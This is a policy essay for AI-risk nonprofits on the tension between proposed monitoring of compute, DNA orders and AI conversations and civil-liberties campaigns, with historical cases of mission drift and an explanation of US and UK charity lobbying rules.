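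Bostrom doesn't propose introducing these tags now. He considers the hypothesis plausible but unproven, and acknowledges that building such a system is dangerous even if nobody intends to switch it on. Still, someone who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to keep very wide surveillance available, while civil liberties groups want to make such surveillance as difficult as possible.

One objection is that the system would have to be implausibly accurate. Suppose it caught 99 percent of the 8,000 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every dangerous person it caught, and still miss 80 people who could each destroy a city. The tags would also be an ideal tool for the permanent dictatorship that many risk groups want to prevent. People who worry about both dangers would have to believe that an attack of this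 kind was much more likely than such a dictatorship before they accepted the tags.

Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, suggests accepting some danger instead. He compares the issue to the debates over encryption and says Americans have always been willing to trade some safety for freedom. This is persuasive about terrorism, which has never threatened everyone's survival, but Bostrom's argument is about dangers large enough that the usual trade might be a bad one.

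A more practical objection is that the most dangerous technologies still depend on something scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, large AI models need thousands of specialized chips, and many ways of making a pathogen involve buying DNA. Watching the few companies that supply these things is much easier than watching everyone who might misuse them. Of the six monitoring proposals, only the scanning of conversations doesn't rely at least partly on this.

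Few organizations are more worried about AI than MIRI, so it is a good test of how far present groups accept Bostrom's more extreme option. Its draft would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no individuals. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable".

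But they also explain why someone might eventually want to do it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below MIRI's threshold for monitoring. By their figures for 16 H100s, the training time would fall from two years to about three days, and after enough years an ordinary computer could train the model.

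The draft therefore restricts research partly so that nobody will have to watch home computers. This burdens a few thousand or tens of thousands of researchers to spare everyone else. The approach differs meaningfully from Bostrom's tags, but only if the research ban works. If the ban failed, MIRI would have to choose between its goal and its objection to monitoring consumers.

Some people who work on AI safety assume that stopping AI development would take a world government and mass surveillance, and give this as a reason to work on something else. MIRI's draft is evidence against this assumption for now, though that evidence gets weaker as algorithms improve.

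### Monitoring that collects less

A group can reduce the conflict by changing its proposals, often without making them much less effective. The simplest change is to monitor facilities instead of people. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Hardly anyone thinks of this as surveillance, because the inspectors learn about the reactor, not the people who use its electricity. An inspector in a data center could do a similar job if the checks did not expose customers' data.

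Some checks can reveal whether someone kept a rule and almost nothing else. With current methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could limit a data center to slow connections and check that nobody had replaced them. They wouldn't need to read users' conversations to know that nobody was training a large model there. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty body is to limit what it sees in this way where possible, so that it doesn't learn military secrets or see users' data. Mechanisms built into chips could do this remotely, but none that would resist a government trying to cheat exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

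DNA screening already has a working example. A supplier doesn't want to reveal its customers' orders to an outside service, and the service doesn't want to publish a list of dangerous sequences, which would help an attacker. The nonprofit SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare the two without revealing either. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short pieces and converts each piece into a number, *h*.
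2. It picks a random secret number, *r*, and sends *h*ʳ to SecureDNA's key servers. Because they don't know *r*, the servers can't work out *h*.
3. The servers raise what they receive to the power of their own secret key, *k*, and return *h*ʳᵏ.
4. The software removes *r*, which leaves *h*ᵏ.
5. A database holds the dangerous sequences in the same scrambled form. If *h*ᵏ is on the list, the order contains a dangerous piece.

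For a harmless order, the service learns almost nothing about the sequence, and the supplier learns only that there was no match. When there is a match, a person still has to find out who the customer is and why they want the DNA, so the few customers whose orders match lose some privacy. A civil liberties group might well accept that loss because the method protects the privacy of nearly everyone who orders something harmless.

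Requiring court orders could resolve much of the dispute over cloud customers. Providers could check the identities of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model, keep the records themselves, and release them to the government only when a judge agreed. This would largely answer the Global Network Initiative's legal objection. Providers would still hold personal data that hackers could steal, but a high computing threshold would mean many fewer records.

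CSET recommends having a certified third party run the servers that ping chips, to avoid conflicts of interest. This could also help with privacy if the third party told the government only about chips that were out of place. But Cotton's bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip, including those that are where they should be.

Time limits can apply to the data or to the law. A rule could require providers to delete a customer's identity records a year after the account closes. A monitoring law could also expire unless Congress renews it, although collection under Section 702 has continued after the law expired. A deletion date probably protects people better, because nobody can search deleted records.

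Limits on sharing data between agencies would also be useful. If the Commerce Department collected foreign cloud customers' names to find dangerous AI projects, ICE might want the same names for deportation cases. A risk group could ask for a clause that allowed the records to be used only for AI security. Campaigners against immigration surveillance want much the same protection for tax and health records. In this case, taking a position on surveillance would make the group's monitoring proposal easier to defend.

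However, privacy protections can make monitoring less effective. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the House committee's version of the act for allowing "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler might be able to prepare for by moving chips out of the building. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random inspections or very short notice. That seems right for a warehouse of AI chips, where a surprise visit reveals little about anyone's private life, but it would be a much worse idea for a researcher's home.

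### Conflicts that remain

AI companies probably cannot look for misuse without examining conversations. Every user's words go through a classifier, including questions about illness, sex or politics, though most users have done nothing suspicious. Companies can delete unflagged conversations quickly and show reviewers only the relevant part of flagged ones. They can also limit the search to a few extreme dangers such as biological weapons. But a government that wanted to find its critics could ask for the same classifier with a different list of topics. A catastrophic-risk organization that asks companies to scan conversations should specify which topics to scan for and oppose adding others.

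It also matters whether companies scan voluntarily. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and a private company can generally search its own systems. But if Congress required AI companies to scan conversations and report users, a court might treat the companies as agents of the government. The police would then be getting the results of a warrantless search of everyone's messages, which is close to what the campaign for warrants opposes.

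The conflict is worst for MIRI's proposed halt, because some of its verification depends on intelligence agencies. Each country would promise not to interfere with the others' "national technical means" of checking compliance, which the draft treaty defines to include signals and cyber intelligence. Taken literally, this seems to mean the United States would tolerate some Chinese interception aimed at American AI projects, as long as it complied with international law. The treaty body would also have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered.

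Scher and colleagues recognize that a government could misuse the powers they propose. As precedent for those powers, they mention that "the U.S. government already conducts extensive surveillance (including against U.S. persons)". An organization that relies on this precedent will find it awkward to campaign against it. They suggest narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards, but they mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently.

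That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks the treaty would stop it, but it doesn't show that the treaty needs every power in the draft. MIRI could, for example, ask that American agencies get a court order before reading an American researcher's messages. It couldn't impose the same rule on Chinese intelligence, so some conflict would remain regardless of American law.

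### Testing a one-sentence principle

A group can find these conflicts before its opponents do by writing down its principle in one sentence and applying it to every monitoring proposal it supports. For example, the principle "Nobody should monitor people who are not suspected of a crime" would rule out most of the six proposals. The proposals would have cloud companies check customers who were not suspected of anything, DNA suppliers screen ordinary scientists, and AI companies scan everyone.

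The staff might then try "Government agencies should need a court order to obtain or search records of a person's movements, messages or associations, except in an emergency." This version specifies what the government must do and names the kinds of records that would help an aspiring dictator find opponents. "Obtain" includes buying, so the sentence supports both halves of the warrant campaign.

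| Proposal | "Nobody should monitor people who are not suspected" | Court order for movements, messages and associations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks | Conflict | Conflict only if the government gets login locations or similar records without an order |
| Chip location checks | Little conflict, since chips belong mostly to companies | No conflict |
| Training run reports | Some conflict, since developers are not suspects | Conflict only if inspectors read private messages in training data |
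| Scanning of conversations | Conflict | No conflict if companies scan voluntarily and police need an order outside emergencies |
| DNA order screening | Conflict | No conflict |
| Verification of a halt | Conflict | Conflict over the monitoring of researchers and the use of intelligence |

An opponent could complain that the staff chose the second sentence to protect their own proposals. To some extent they did, so they need a reason for the line they drew. Records of where people go, whom they talk to and what they say can reveal a political movement before it acts, while the location of a chip in a data center can't. That would be a good reason even if the group had no chip bill to defend. But a list of everyone who rents cloud servers could also identify dissidents, especially in countries where they depend on foreign websites. The group might therefore add identity records to the sentence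 and accept that the 2024 cloud proposal would need a court order.

The second sentence also shows which surveillance campaigns the group has committed itself to. It would restrict police who used face recognition to identify everyone at a protest, but wouldn't support a complete ban. It would require a court order before an American agency used spyware on someone's phone, but it doesn't cover selling spyware to other governments. For immigration enforcement, the staff would have to decide whether "obtain" includes getting files from another agency. If it does, the sentence also covers part of that campaign, and the group should decide whether it is willing to say so when a Republican senator asks.

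MIRI couldn't adopt the sentence without changing its treaty or making an exception for it in the sentence. It could reasonably add one, since it believes everyone's life is at stake, but it would have to explain why the FBI shouldn't also get an exception when the FBI makes the same argument about terrorism. MIRI might answer that its exception covers thousands of people in one profession, while the FBI can search for any American. Civil liberties groups may not accept that answer, so it would be better to ask them before publishing the sentence.

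## Guarding against mission drift

A group that publishes a principle about surveillance will soon hear from people who want it to act on that principle. Suppose a frontier-risk group with twelve employees signs one letter on data brokers. The organizers add it to their contact list and send it the next letter, which asks for more. The group could have ignored such requests before it signed the first letter, but now a refusal looks like a change of mind, and somebody has to explain it to recent allies.

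After a while the requests take so much time that the group hires someone to handle them. The best applicants have worked on privacy and want the job for that reason. A foundation that cares about civil liberties offers to pay half the salary, and later pays for an assistant. After two years, stopping would mean laying off two people, losing a grant and letting down allies who rely on the group. The director now spends a day a week on surveillance, and a Senate aide who used to call the group with questions about AI models thinks of it as one more privacy organization.

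Each step in this story made sense given the one before, but it was mission drift because the board never discussed whether the group should become partly a privacy organization. A second request can be bigger than the first, as it was for the Alliance for Secure AI between March and June 2026. The Alliance may have agreed with everything in the longer letter, so this isn't evidence that it drifted.

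Organizations also change their work for good reasons, as Encode did when its founder changed her mind about what AI would be able to do. *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement* (Karpf, 2025) gives an older example from the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organization. Karpf studies social movements and sits on the club's board. The club worked almost entirely on public lands for about sixty years, but in the 1960s it took up pesticides and toxic waste. Few environmentalists today would side with Alexander Hildebrand, a director who thought this would dilute the club's work and dismissed Rachel Carson, who had written the best-known book on pesticides, as "some woman who is not a scientist".

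A board can't wait decades to find out who was right, but it can check whether something outside the organization has changed, such as the evidence or the law, and whether anyone decided to take on the work before it began. A deliberate decision can still be a bad one. The board can also ask whether it would start the program today if it had no staff or grant for it. If it wouldn't, but the program continues anyway, that is probably because ending it would be difficult.

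### The Sierra Club and immigration

In 1996 the Sierra Club's board decided to take no position on immigration, and the club stayed officially neutral for seventeen years. Robbie Cox, the club's president at the time, said in an interview for the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hostile Takeover* that volunteer leaders had warned the board about new members who were joining to push the issue. These members wanted the club to support lower immigration because a growing population puts pressure on land and water.

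Supporters of immigration limits needed only 1,300 signatures to force a vote in the Sierra Club, which had about half a million members. High Country News' *Give me your tired, your poor, your huddled masses* describes how an outside group, Population-Environment Balance, urged its members to join the club before the deadline so that they could vote for the limits. In April 1998 the club announced that 60 percent had voted for neutrality and 40 percent for lower immigration. Turnout was 78,069, about 15 percent of the membership.

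The losing side then tried to win control of the board. By 2004, three advocates of immigration control were among its 15 directors, and winning all five seats up for election that year would have given them a majority. More than 22 percent of members voted, a record. The candidates the leadership backed got over 110,000 votes each, while Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado and the best-known challenger, got 13,090, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Migrant Slate Rejected by Sierra Club* (2004). The next year, members voted on the policy itself and rejected lower limits on migration by 102,455 to 19,898, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate*.

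This is good evidence that people will try to use a respected organization for their own issue, and that keeping them out can take a lot of work. Most catastrophic-risk organizations are probably safer from this danger, since staff-run nonprofits don't let members vote on policy. Newcomers would have to gain influence as employees or donors instead.

The votes are weaker evidence that members wanted the club to stay focused. The campaign for lower immigration had attracted accusations of racism, and many members may have voted against it for that reason. Money may also have mattered, since the donor David Gelbaum acknowledged, according to OC Weekly, that he had threatened to stop giving if the club turned against immigration. Neither explanation implies that members would have objected to the club supporting immigration.

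In 2013 the board took the other side and endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. The reasons given in the Sierra Club's *A Path to the Future* (2013) would be familiar to people who favor broad alliances. The club's polls showed that 90 percent of Latino voters preferred clean energy to fossil fuels, but many potential supporters had no civil rights in public life. Colorlines' *How the Sierra Club Learned to Love Immigration* describes the announcement as mostly making official what the club was already doing, such as opposing a wall on the Mexican border. It is natural to suspect drift when an organization's work changes before its policy. But a wall across wild land is also an environmental issue, so the club could have reached its position without drifting.

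### The Sierra Club after 2020

The club's agenda widened further after 2020. In June 2022 its board endorsed "comprehensive, voluntary reproductive health care for all" (Sierra Club, 2022). The directors voted on this, so it was issue expansion, whatever its merits. In November 2025 the New York Times published a long report, *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* (Fahrenthold and Brown, 2025), and the club's leaders disputed nearly all of it.

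In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) replied that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, a figure apparently not adjusted for inflation. She said that 2019 looked like a peak because accounting rules count a gift for several years' work in the year it arrives. The club had also changed how it counts members, which makes its membership hard to compare over time. It now reports 3.38 million members and supporters, including those on its active email lists.

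Karpf blames the pandemic for more than half of the Sierra Club's internal trouble. Volunteers run much of the club, and they lost some of the trust they rely on when they stopped meeting in person. Donald Trump's first election had brought environmental groups a surge of donations and volunteers, but his second did not. Karpf also thinks the reporters confused arguments about salaries and complaint procedures with the club's public campaigns, which were still about climate.

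Karpf and Blackford both help run the club, so they have reasons to defend it. But some of its troubles clearly had other causes. Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave* reports that the board put Ben Jealous, then executive director, on leave in 2025 after complaints about his leadership and a no-confidence vote by the staff union. The chief strategy officer had left earlier that year after employees learned he was also lobbying for a cryptocurrency company.

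In the spring of 2023, the Sierra Club laid off its whole equity team, which worked on diversity within the organization, and several people who worked on environmental justice. Green 2.0, which tracks diversity at environmental groups, carries an account of how this made the conflict worse. Jealous described the layoffs as part of a broader restructuring, so they may have been about money. The club did not abandon its commitment to equity, and its *Board of Directors Election 2027* still asks directors to make equity, inclusion and justice central to their work. A risk group that wanted to drop a two-person surveillance program would have a smaller version of the same problem, because the people it laid off would have friends on the staff and among its allies.

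### SANE, Vietnam and the nuclear freeze

The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) is closer to today's catastrophic-risk organizations. Activists founded it in 1957 to stop nuclear testing, and they got much of what they wanted when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. SANE's leaders then turned to opposing the Vietnam War. In 1967 several of them resigned, including Norman Cousins and the executive director, Donald Keys. Membership and influence fell steeply, according to a history by EBSCO, and in 1969 SANE returned to campaigning about weapons.

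SANE may have been in trouble before it took up Vietnam, so its decline may not be a simple warning against adding causes. Time's *Protest*, a 1967 article, described it as "virtually devoid of purpose" since the treaty. If that was right, SANE took up Vietnam partly to find new work, and it might have shrunk just as much without it.

The leaders who threatened to resign also didn't object to opposing the war. Time reported that their complaint was about colleagues who thought society had to be overturned before peace was possible. They were especially angry about Benjamin Spock, the famous pediatrician, who spoke for SANE while co-chairing the National Conference for New Politics, a group that had called Israel "imperialist". SANE had tried to keep some distance from its more radical allies. It declined to endorse a large antiwar protest that spring, although Keys said its members would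 take part as individuals, according to a clipping in the papers of the Spring Mobilization Committee (1967). That compromise evidently wasn't enough. People may judge a risk group by what its best-known employee says elsewhere, even if the group's policy on surveillance is careful.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s shows how popular a single demand can be. Campaigners asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the fall of 1982, voters approved the idea in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

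Having one demand didn't protect the campaign from decline. News coverage fell off after 1983, and the International Disarmament Institute attributes the slowdown to internal organizational problems and Ronald Reagan's reelection in 1984. SANE had recovered under new leaders and, according to another EBSCO article, reached 100,000 members in 1984. The two organizations merged in 1987 and later took the name Peace Action, under which they signed the March 2026 letter on data brokers. It is hard to draw a rule about survival from this history, since SANE had split over Vietnam and still lasted long enough to merge with the campaign that had kept to a single demand.

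### The NAACP's refusal in 1967

On 4 April 1967, Martin Luther King denounced the Vietnam War in a speech in New York. Six days later the board of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest civil rights organization, unanimously called any attempt to merge the civil rights and peace movements "a serious tactical mistake". The board stated, "We are not a peace organization nor a foreign policy association" (*N.A.A.C.P. Decries Stand of Dr. King on Vietnam*, New York Times, 1967). It pointed out that other groups already existed to work for peace, much as a catastrophic-risk organization might point out that EFF and the ACLU already campaign against surveillance.

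King said he had never proposed a merger. The FBI's *Transcript of Conference Call with Stanley D. Levison*, which records a conversation with one of his advisers, includes a statement that King's organization had no intention of reducing its civil rights work. *Dr. King's Response* (Davies, 1967) reports that he also promised donors not to move civil rights money to other purposes. King and the NAACP disagreed about whether to speak, but both thought they had to protect their civil rights work.

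The NAACP had other reasons for keeping quiet. *The response of the moderate wing of the Civil Rights Movement* (Hall, 2003) describes how close its director, Roy Wilkins, was to President Lyndon Johnson, who had signed the major civil rights laws and was running the war. Wilkins and his allies expected to lose Johnson's help at home if they broke with him over Vietnam. Many of the NAACP's leaders were also firm anti-communists who thought the war was just. The NAACP had taken positions on foreign policy before, condemning the American occupation of Haiti in 1915 and supporting the Korean War in 1951.

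Even so, its members were divided about what the organization should do. Herbert Hill, its labor secretary in those years, told Hall in 2000 that most delegates to its conventions probably opposed the war, but that a majority might still have voted against the NAACP taking a position. They could think the war was wrong without thinking that opposing it was the NAACP's job. Hill was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and he admitted that the staff kept antiwar resolutions from reaching the floor, so nobody knows how such a vote would have gone.

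The groups that loudly opposed the war did much worse afterwards than the NAACP. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the Congress of Racial Equality and King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference all shrank drastically in the late 1960s, while the NAACP declined but survived as a national organization with some power. Hall suggests that the NAACP's caution was perhaps justified, but other factors may explain the difference. The first two groups had also become much more radical about American society in general, the third lost King to an assassin in April 1968, and the NAACP was older and larger to begin with. The NAACP's caution may also have lost it members. In 1966 its director of branches, Gloster Current, told a staff meeting that Wilkins's closeness to Johnson was one reason membership was falling. Wilkins demanded evidence or an apology, and Current apologized without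 fully retracting the claim.

The NAACP changed its position in 1969, after Richard Nixon had replaced Johnson and opposition to the war had become respectable. Its convention called the war "cruel, inhuman, and unjust" and asked for a speedy withdrawal. But when organizers of an antiwar march asked for the NAACP's endorsement in January 1971, Wilkins declined because the organization was busy with a membership drive. Some branches and staff supported the march anyway. The NAACP held a public position on Vietnam without turning into a peace organization, which is encouraging for a risk group that wants to sign a letter on surveillance and then go back to work. Hall thinks, though, that the NAACP managed this partly because few members pressed it to do more.

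We remember these organizations partly because their quarrels were public. Groups that added an issue without trouble, or that closed quietly, rarely become case studies. A fairer test would compare many organizations, including ones that closed. *Bending with the Wind* (Minkoff, 1999) takes a similarly broad approach to strategic change among women's and racial minority organizations. But a group can change its strategy, for example from protest to lobbying, without adding an issue, so even a clear result about strategic change wouldn't settle what happens when groups add issues.

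### Whether a more popular cause would take over

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety is unusually easy for other causes to capture. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and feel betrayed when the demand changes. AI safety groups have to change their demands often because the technology keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand.

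He adds that such a movement couldn't tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can switch from seat belts to speed limits and still know they are doing the same job, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a movement that can't measure its progress to turn to nearby causes that are easier to explain, such as anger at technology companies, discrimination or the environment, until it becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

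He is writing about a mass movement, whereas a nonprofit with twelve employees can change its demands in an afternoon. But small groups also have trouble measuring success, which makes work on surveillance tempting. The campaign for warrants has a bill, a deadline and a vote count. Someone who has spent two years on AI safety without visible results might be glad to work on a problem where they would at least know if they had won.

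Blackford makes the usual argument against a narrow agenda. If only a narrow group of people cares about the environment, she writes, "our wins will be limited", and only a broad movement can achieve large changes. This is a fair point about supporters, and Encode's experience with preemption supports it. But an organization can have many supporters without working on many issues. The freeze campaign had one demand and the support of most Americans, and the musicians and parents who fought preemption alongside Encode didn't have to start campaigning about AI catastrophes.

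But the freeze was much easier to explain than most AI safety policies, so a frontier-risk group may need allies more than the freeze campaign did. Leicht partly accepts this. He wants a mixture of narrow organizations, each with its own constituency, and praises Encode for combining its youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material, which, like surveillance, is a step away from catastrophic risk. He objects to building a broad movement that other causes can take over, so his argument leaves room for a group to do limited work on surveillance.

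### Safeguards and how to check them

A group can limit that work in advance. The settings in the table are examples for the group with twelve employees. A larger or more cautious group would choose different ones.

| Safeguard | Example | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule on what the group won't support | No positions on deportation numbers, police budgets or candidates | A year passes without a refusal, or exceptions become common |
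| Cap on staff time | 480 hours a year, or 2 percent | Staff stop recording hours, or the cap rises twice |
| End date | 30 June 2027 | The board extends it without comparing other uses of the time |
| Core measure, reviewed each quarter | Committee offices committed to the group's AI safety bill | Staff replace the measure, or miss the target without changing anything |

Encode's "bright lines" are a rule of this kind, though Revanur didn't tell 80,000 Hours whether they are in writing. A written rule makes a refusal seem less personal because an employee can show it to the ally. The group should also keep a list of its allies' requests and its answers. If it agreed to every request, the board should read the list to check whether they were all reasonable.

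The cap has to fit the work. At the hours in the earlier worked example, a cap of 480 hours would cover a dozen letters and four rounds of expert testimony, with 32 hours left over. A full-time campaigner would need 2,000 hours, so the group couldn't hire one without raising the cap, which the board would have to discuss. People tend to leave phone calls and reading off their timesheets, so someone could check the records against the director's calendar for one week each quarter, since the director's time is usually the hardest to replace.

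A calendar date is a better end point than an event. A group might promise to stop once Congress has decided on Section 702, but Congress tends to renew the law for short periods, so there may never be a final decision. The example date falls about three months after the court's current approval is due to expire. The group should tell its allies the date when it joins, so that leaving doesn't look like desertion, and give anyone it hires for the work a contract that ends the same day. The work then stops on that day unless the board votes to continue. A funder's restrictions on a grant can interfere with stopping, so the grant should end that day too.

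The problem Leicht describes makes it harder to choose a core measure. The number of committee offices the group has won over is only a rough guide to whether the world is safer, but staff can count it and would notice if it stopped rising. A fall wouldn't prove that surveillance work was to blame, since an election could also cause one. The group can make the comparison a little fairer by writing down, before the campaign begins, how many offices it would expect to win over each quarter without the campaign.

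None of these numbers measures whether outsiders still understand what the group is for. Once a year, someone could ask ten congressional aides and funders to describe its work in a sentence. If three of them mention privacy before AI, the group has a problem even if it has stayed within its limit on hours. Someone who doesn't work on surveillance should run this survey and report to the board, because the people hired for the campaign could lose their jobs over the answers.

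## Checking what funders and legal form allow

The group in that example chose its own limit of 480 hours a year. Tax law and funders' terms also set limits, which apply however good the campaign is, so the group should check both before it promises anything to allies.

### What counts as lobbying

Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A 501(c)(3) group could not have helped Alex Bores in his primary, even if it supported the RAISE Act. It may do a limited amount of lobbying.

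"Lobbying" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a charity lobbies directly when it tells legislators or their staff its view of specific legislation, which can include a proposal not yet introduced. A public appeal about legislation usually counts as grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving a senator's phone number. Some paid advertisements about highly publicized bills come under a stricter rule.

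Much of the work a risk group might do on surveillance therefore isn't lobbying. Courts and agencies are not legislative bodies, so a charity could file a brief like the one from the ACLU and CDT, or comment on a Commerce Department rule, without using its lobbying allowance. A study of how well AI models can identify people from location records would also be exempt, provided it gave readers enough of the facts on both sides to form their own opinion. It could conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill, as long as it didn't tell readers to write to their senators.

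If a group mails such a study to 10,000 supporters and asks them to contact Congress, whatever it spent on the research in the previous six months may count as grassroots lobbying. The group can usually avoid this by first distributing the study widely without that request.

Expert testimony, the most valuable action in the earlier worked example, counts as lobbying if the expert volunteers to testify against a bill. Technical advice that a committee requests in writing is exempt, but a letter from one senator's office isn't enough. A group with a useful witness should therefore ask the committee for a written invitation.

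The table applies these definitions to the four test campaigns. A lawyer should check any real case.

| Campaign | Probably lobbying | Probably not lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Asking Congress to require a court order | Filing a brief in a case about searches of the Section 702 database |
| Police facial recognition | Asking a city council for a ban | Asking a police chief to stop using the software |
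| Commercial spyware | Asking Congress to replace the 2023 executive order with a statute | Asking the Commerce Department to restrict a seller |
| Immigration surveillance | Asking Congress to stop agencies from sharing files with ICE | Asking ICE or Palantir to end a contract |

City councils count as legislatures, so a charity that has carefully tracked its lobbying in Congress could still exceed its lobbying limit by campaigning in several cities.

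The definitions also give a charity some reason to be vague. In one of the regulation's examples, a pamphlet asks people to send their legislators a coupon that reads "I support a drug-free America". This isn't lobbying, because the phrase doesn't identify any bill. A general statement against mass surveillance, like Max Tegmark's in February, might not count as lobbying either. But Congress could agree with such a statement and still leave the data broker loophole open.

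### Working out the limit

A charity can choose between two ways of measuring its lobbying. By default, the law requires only that lobbying not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does, which leaves it unsure how much is allowed. If it loses its exemption for lobbying too much, the IRS can tax it 5 percent of that year's lobbying costs, and can charge managers another 5 percent if they approved the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

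The alternative, under section 501(h), is a limit in dollars. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the percentages, which apply to what the charity spends on its exempt purposes. For a group that spends $3 million a year, the calculation looks like this:

| Part of the spending | Percentage | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
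| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total | | $300,000 |

Appeals to the public may use at most a quarter of the total (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so this group could spend $75,000 on them. It can choose the dollar limit by filing the one-page Form 5768 at any time during the tax year. A group whose tax year ends on 31 December could still file this month and have the limit apply to anything it has done on the defense bill.

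Signing a sign-on letter about a bill uses very little of the $300,000 allowance. The Alliance for Justice's *Maximize Your Lobbying Limit* (2015) explains that a charity has to count staff pay and benefits, including for time spent preparing. The earlier estimate of $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work comes to $100 an hour, so a letter that takes four hours costs $400, and the group could sign 750 of them a year within the allowance. If staff spent all 480 hours of the group's self-imposed cap on lobbying, the cost would be $48,000, or 16 percent of the allowance.

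A full-time campaigner who did nothing but lobby, however, would use $200,000 of the allowance in salary and overheads, or two thirds of it. The group in the worked example might already have someone lobbying full time for its AI safety bill, at the same cost. Together they would spend $400,000, which is $100,000 over the allowance, and the group would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $25,000. A group that lobbies excessively over four years can also lose its tax exemption. So a surveillance campaigner at a charity of this size should spend much of the year on research, briefs and agency rules, or the campaign will reduce how much the group can lobby for its main bill.

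A charity reaches its limit on public appeals sooner. ARI's advertisements against the Trahan draft cost at least $100,000, which would have exceeded that limit for our $3 million charity if they counted as grassroots lobbying. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the tax applies to the larger of two excesses, the amount over the overall lobbying limit or the amount over the grassroots limit. If the charity spent $100,000 on public appeals and $50,000 on direct lobbying, it would be well within its overall limit but would still owe $6,250.

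Large charities can spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying, because the limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million in spending. The cap was the same in the 2011 regulation, so inflation has tightened it since then. The $1 million is about 2 percent of what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. At most $250,000 of it could pay for public appeals, so an $8 million advertising campaign like the institute's could not ask viewers to call Congress about a bill. A campaign that only warned about AI in general would not count toward the limit.

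### Groups that can lobby freely

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit. It can also support candidates as long as this isn't its main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010), though it may owe tax on some of that spending. But donors can't deduct their gifts. For a donor who saves 30 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $100,000 to a charity costs $70,000, while giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000.

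Many groups pair a charity, which uses tax-deductible gifts to fund research and public education, with a separate 501(c)(4) that does most of the lobbying. The Center for AI Safety is paired with its Action Fund, and the ACLU Foundation with the ACLU. The two organizations can share staff and offices, but they have to keep separate accounts, and the charity can't subsidize its partner's election work. The Alliance for Justice's *The Connection* explains how to set up such a pair.

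Having a partner organization removes most of the conflict over the charity's lobbying allowance, and it makes the choice of who signs a letter more important. A letter signed by the Action Fund uses none of the charity's allowance, but a Senate aide will probably see the two as the same organization, so having a partner does almost nothing to reduce partisan exposure.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have stricter rules than the charities they support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) makes any money a foundation spends on trying to influence legislation a "taxable expenditure". Foundations can still support advocacy groups, because a charity can use part of a general support grant to lobby, provided it and the foundation haven't agreed on that use. Such an agreement, called earmarking, doesn't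 have to be in writing.

A foundation can normally fund the part of a project's budget that isn't for lobbying. Suppose a charity's surveillance project costs $200,000, of which $50,000 is for lobbying. A foundation could give up to $150,000, and the charity would have to find the rest elsewhere. A group that wants a foundation to pay for a campaigner should therefore separate lobbying from everything else in its budget. It should also avoid telling the foundation in an email that the grant will help pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

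### Charities in Britain

In England and Wales, the rules on charity campaigning set no spending limit and depend more on what the campaign is for. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines "political activity" as trying to change, or keep, a law or a government decision in any country. A charity may do this if it supports the charity's purpose. It may even put all its resources into political activity for a while, as in the commission's example of a village preservation charity fighting a large housing development. But political activity can't permanently be a charity's only activity, or be the reason it exists.

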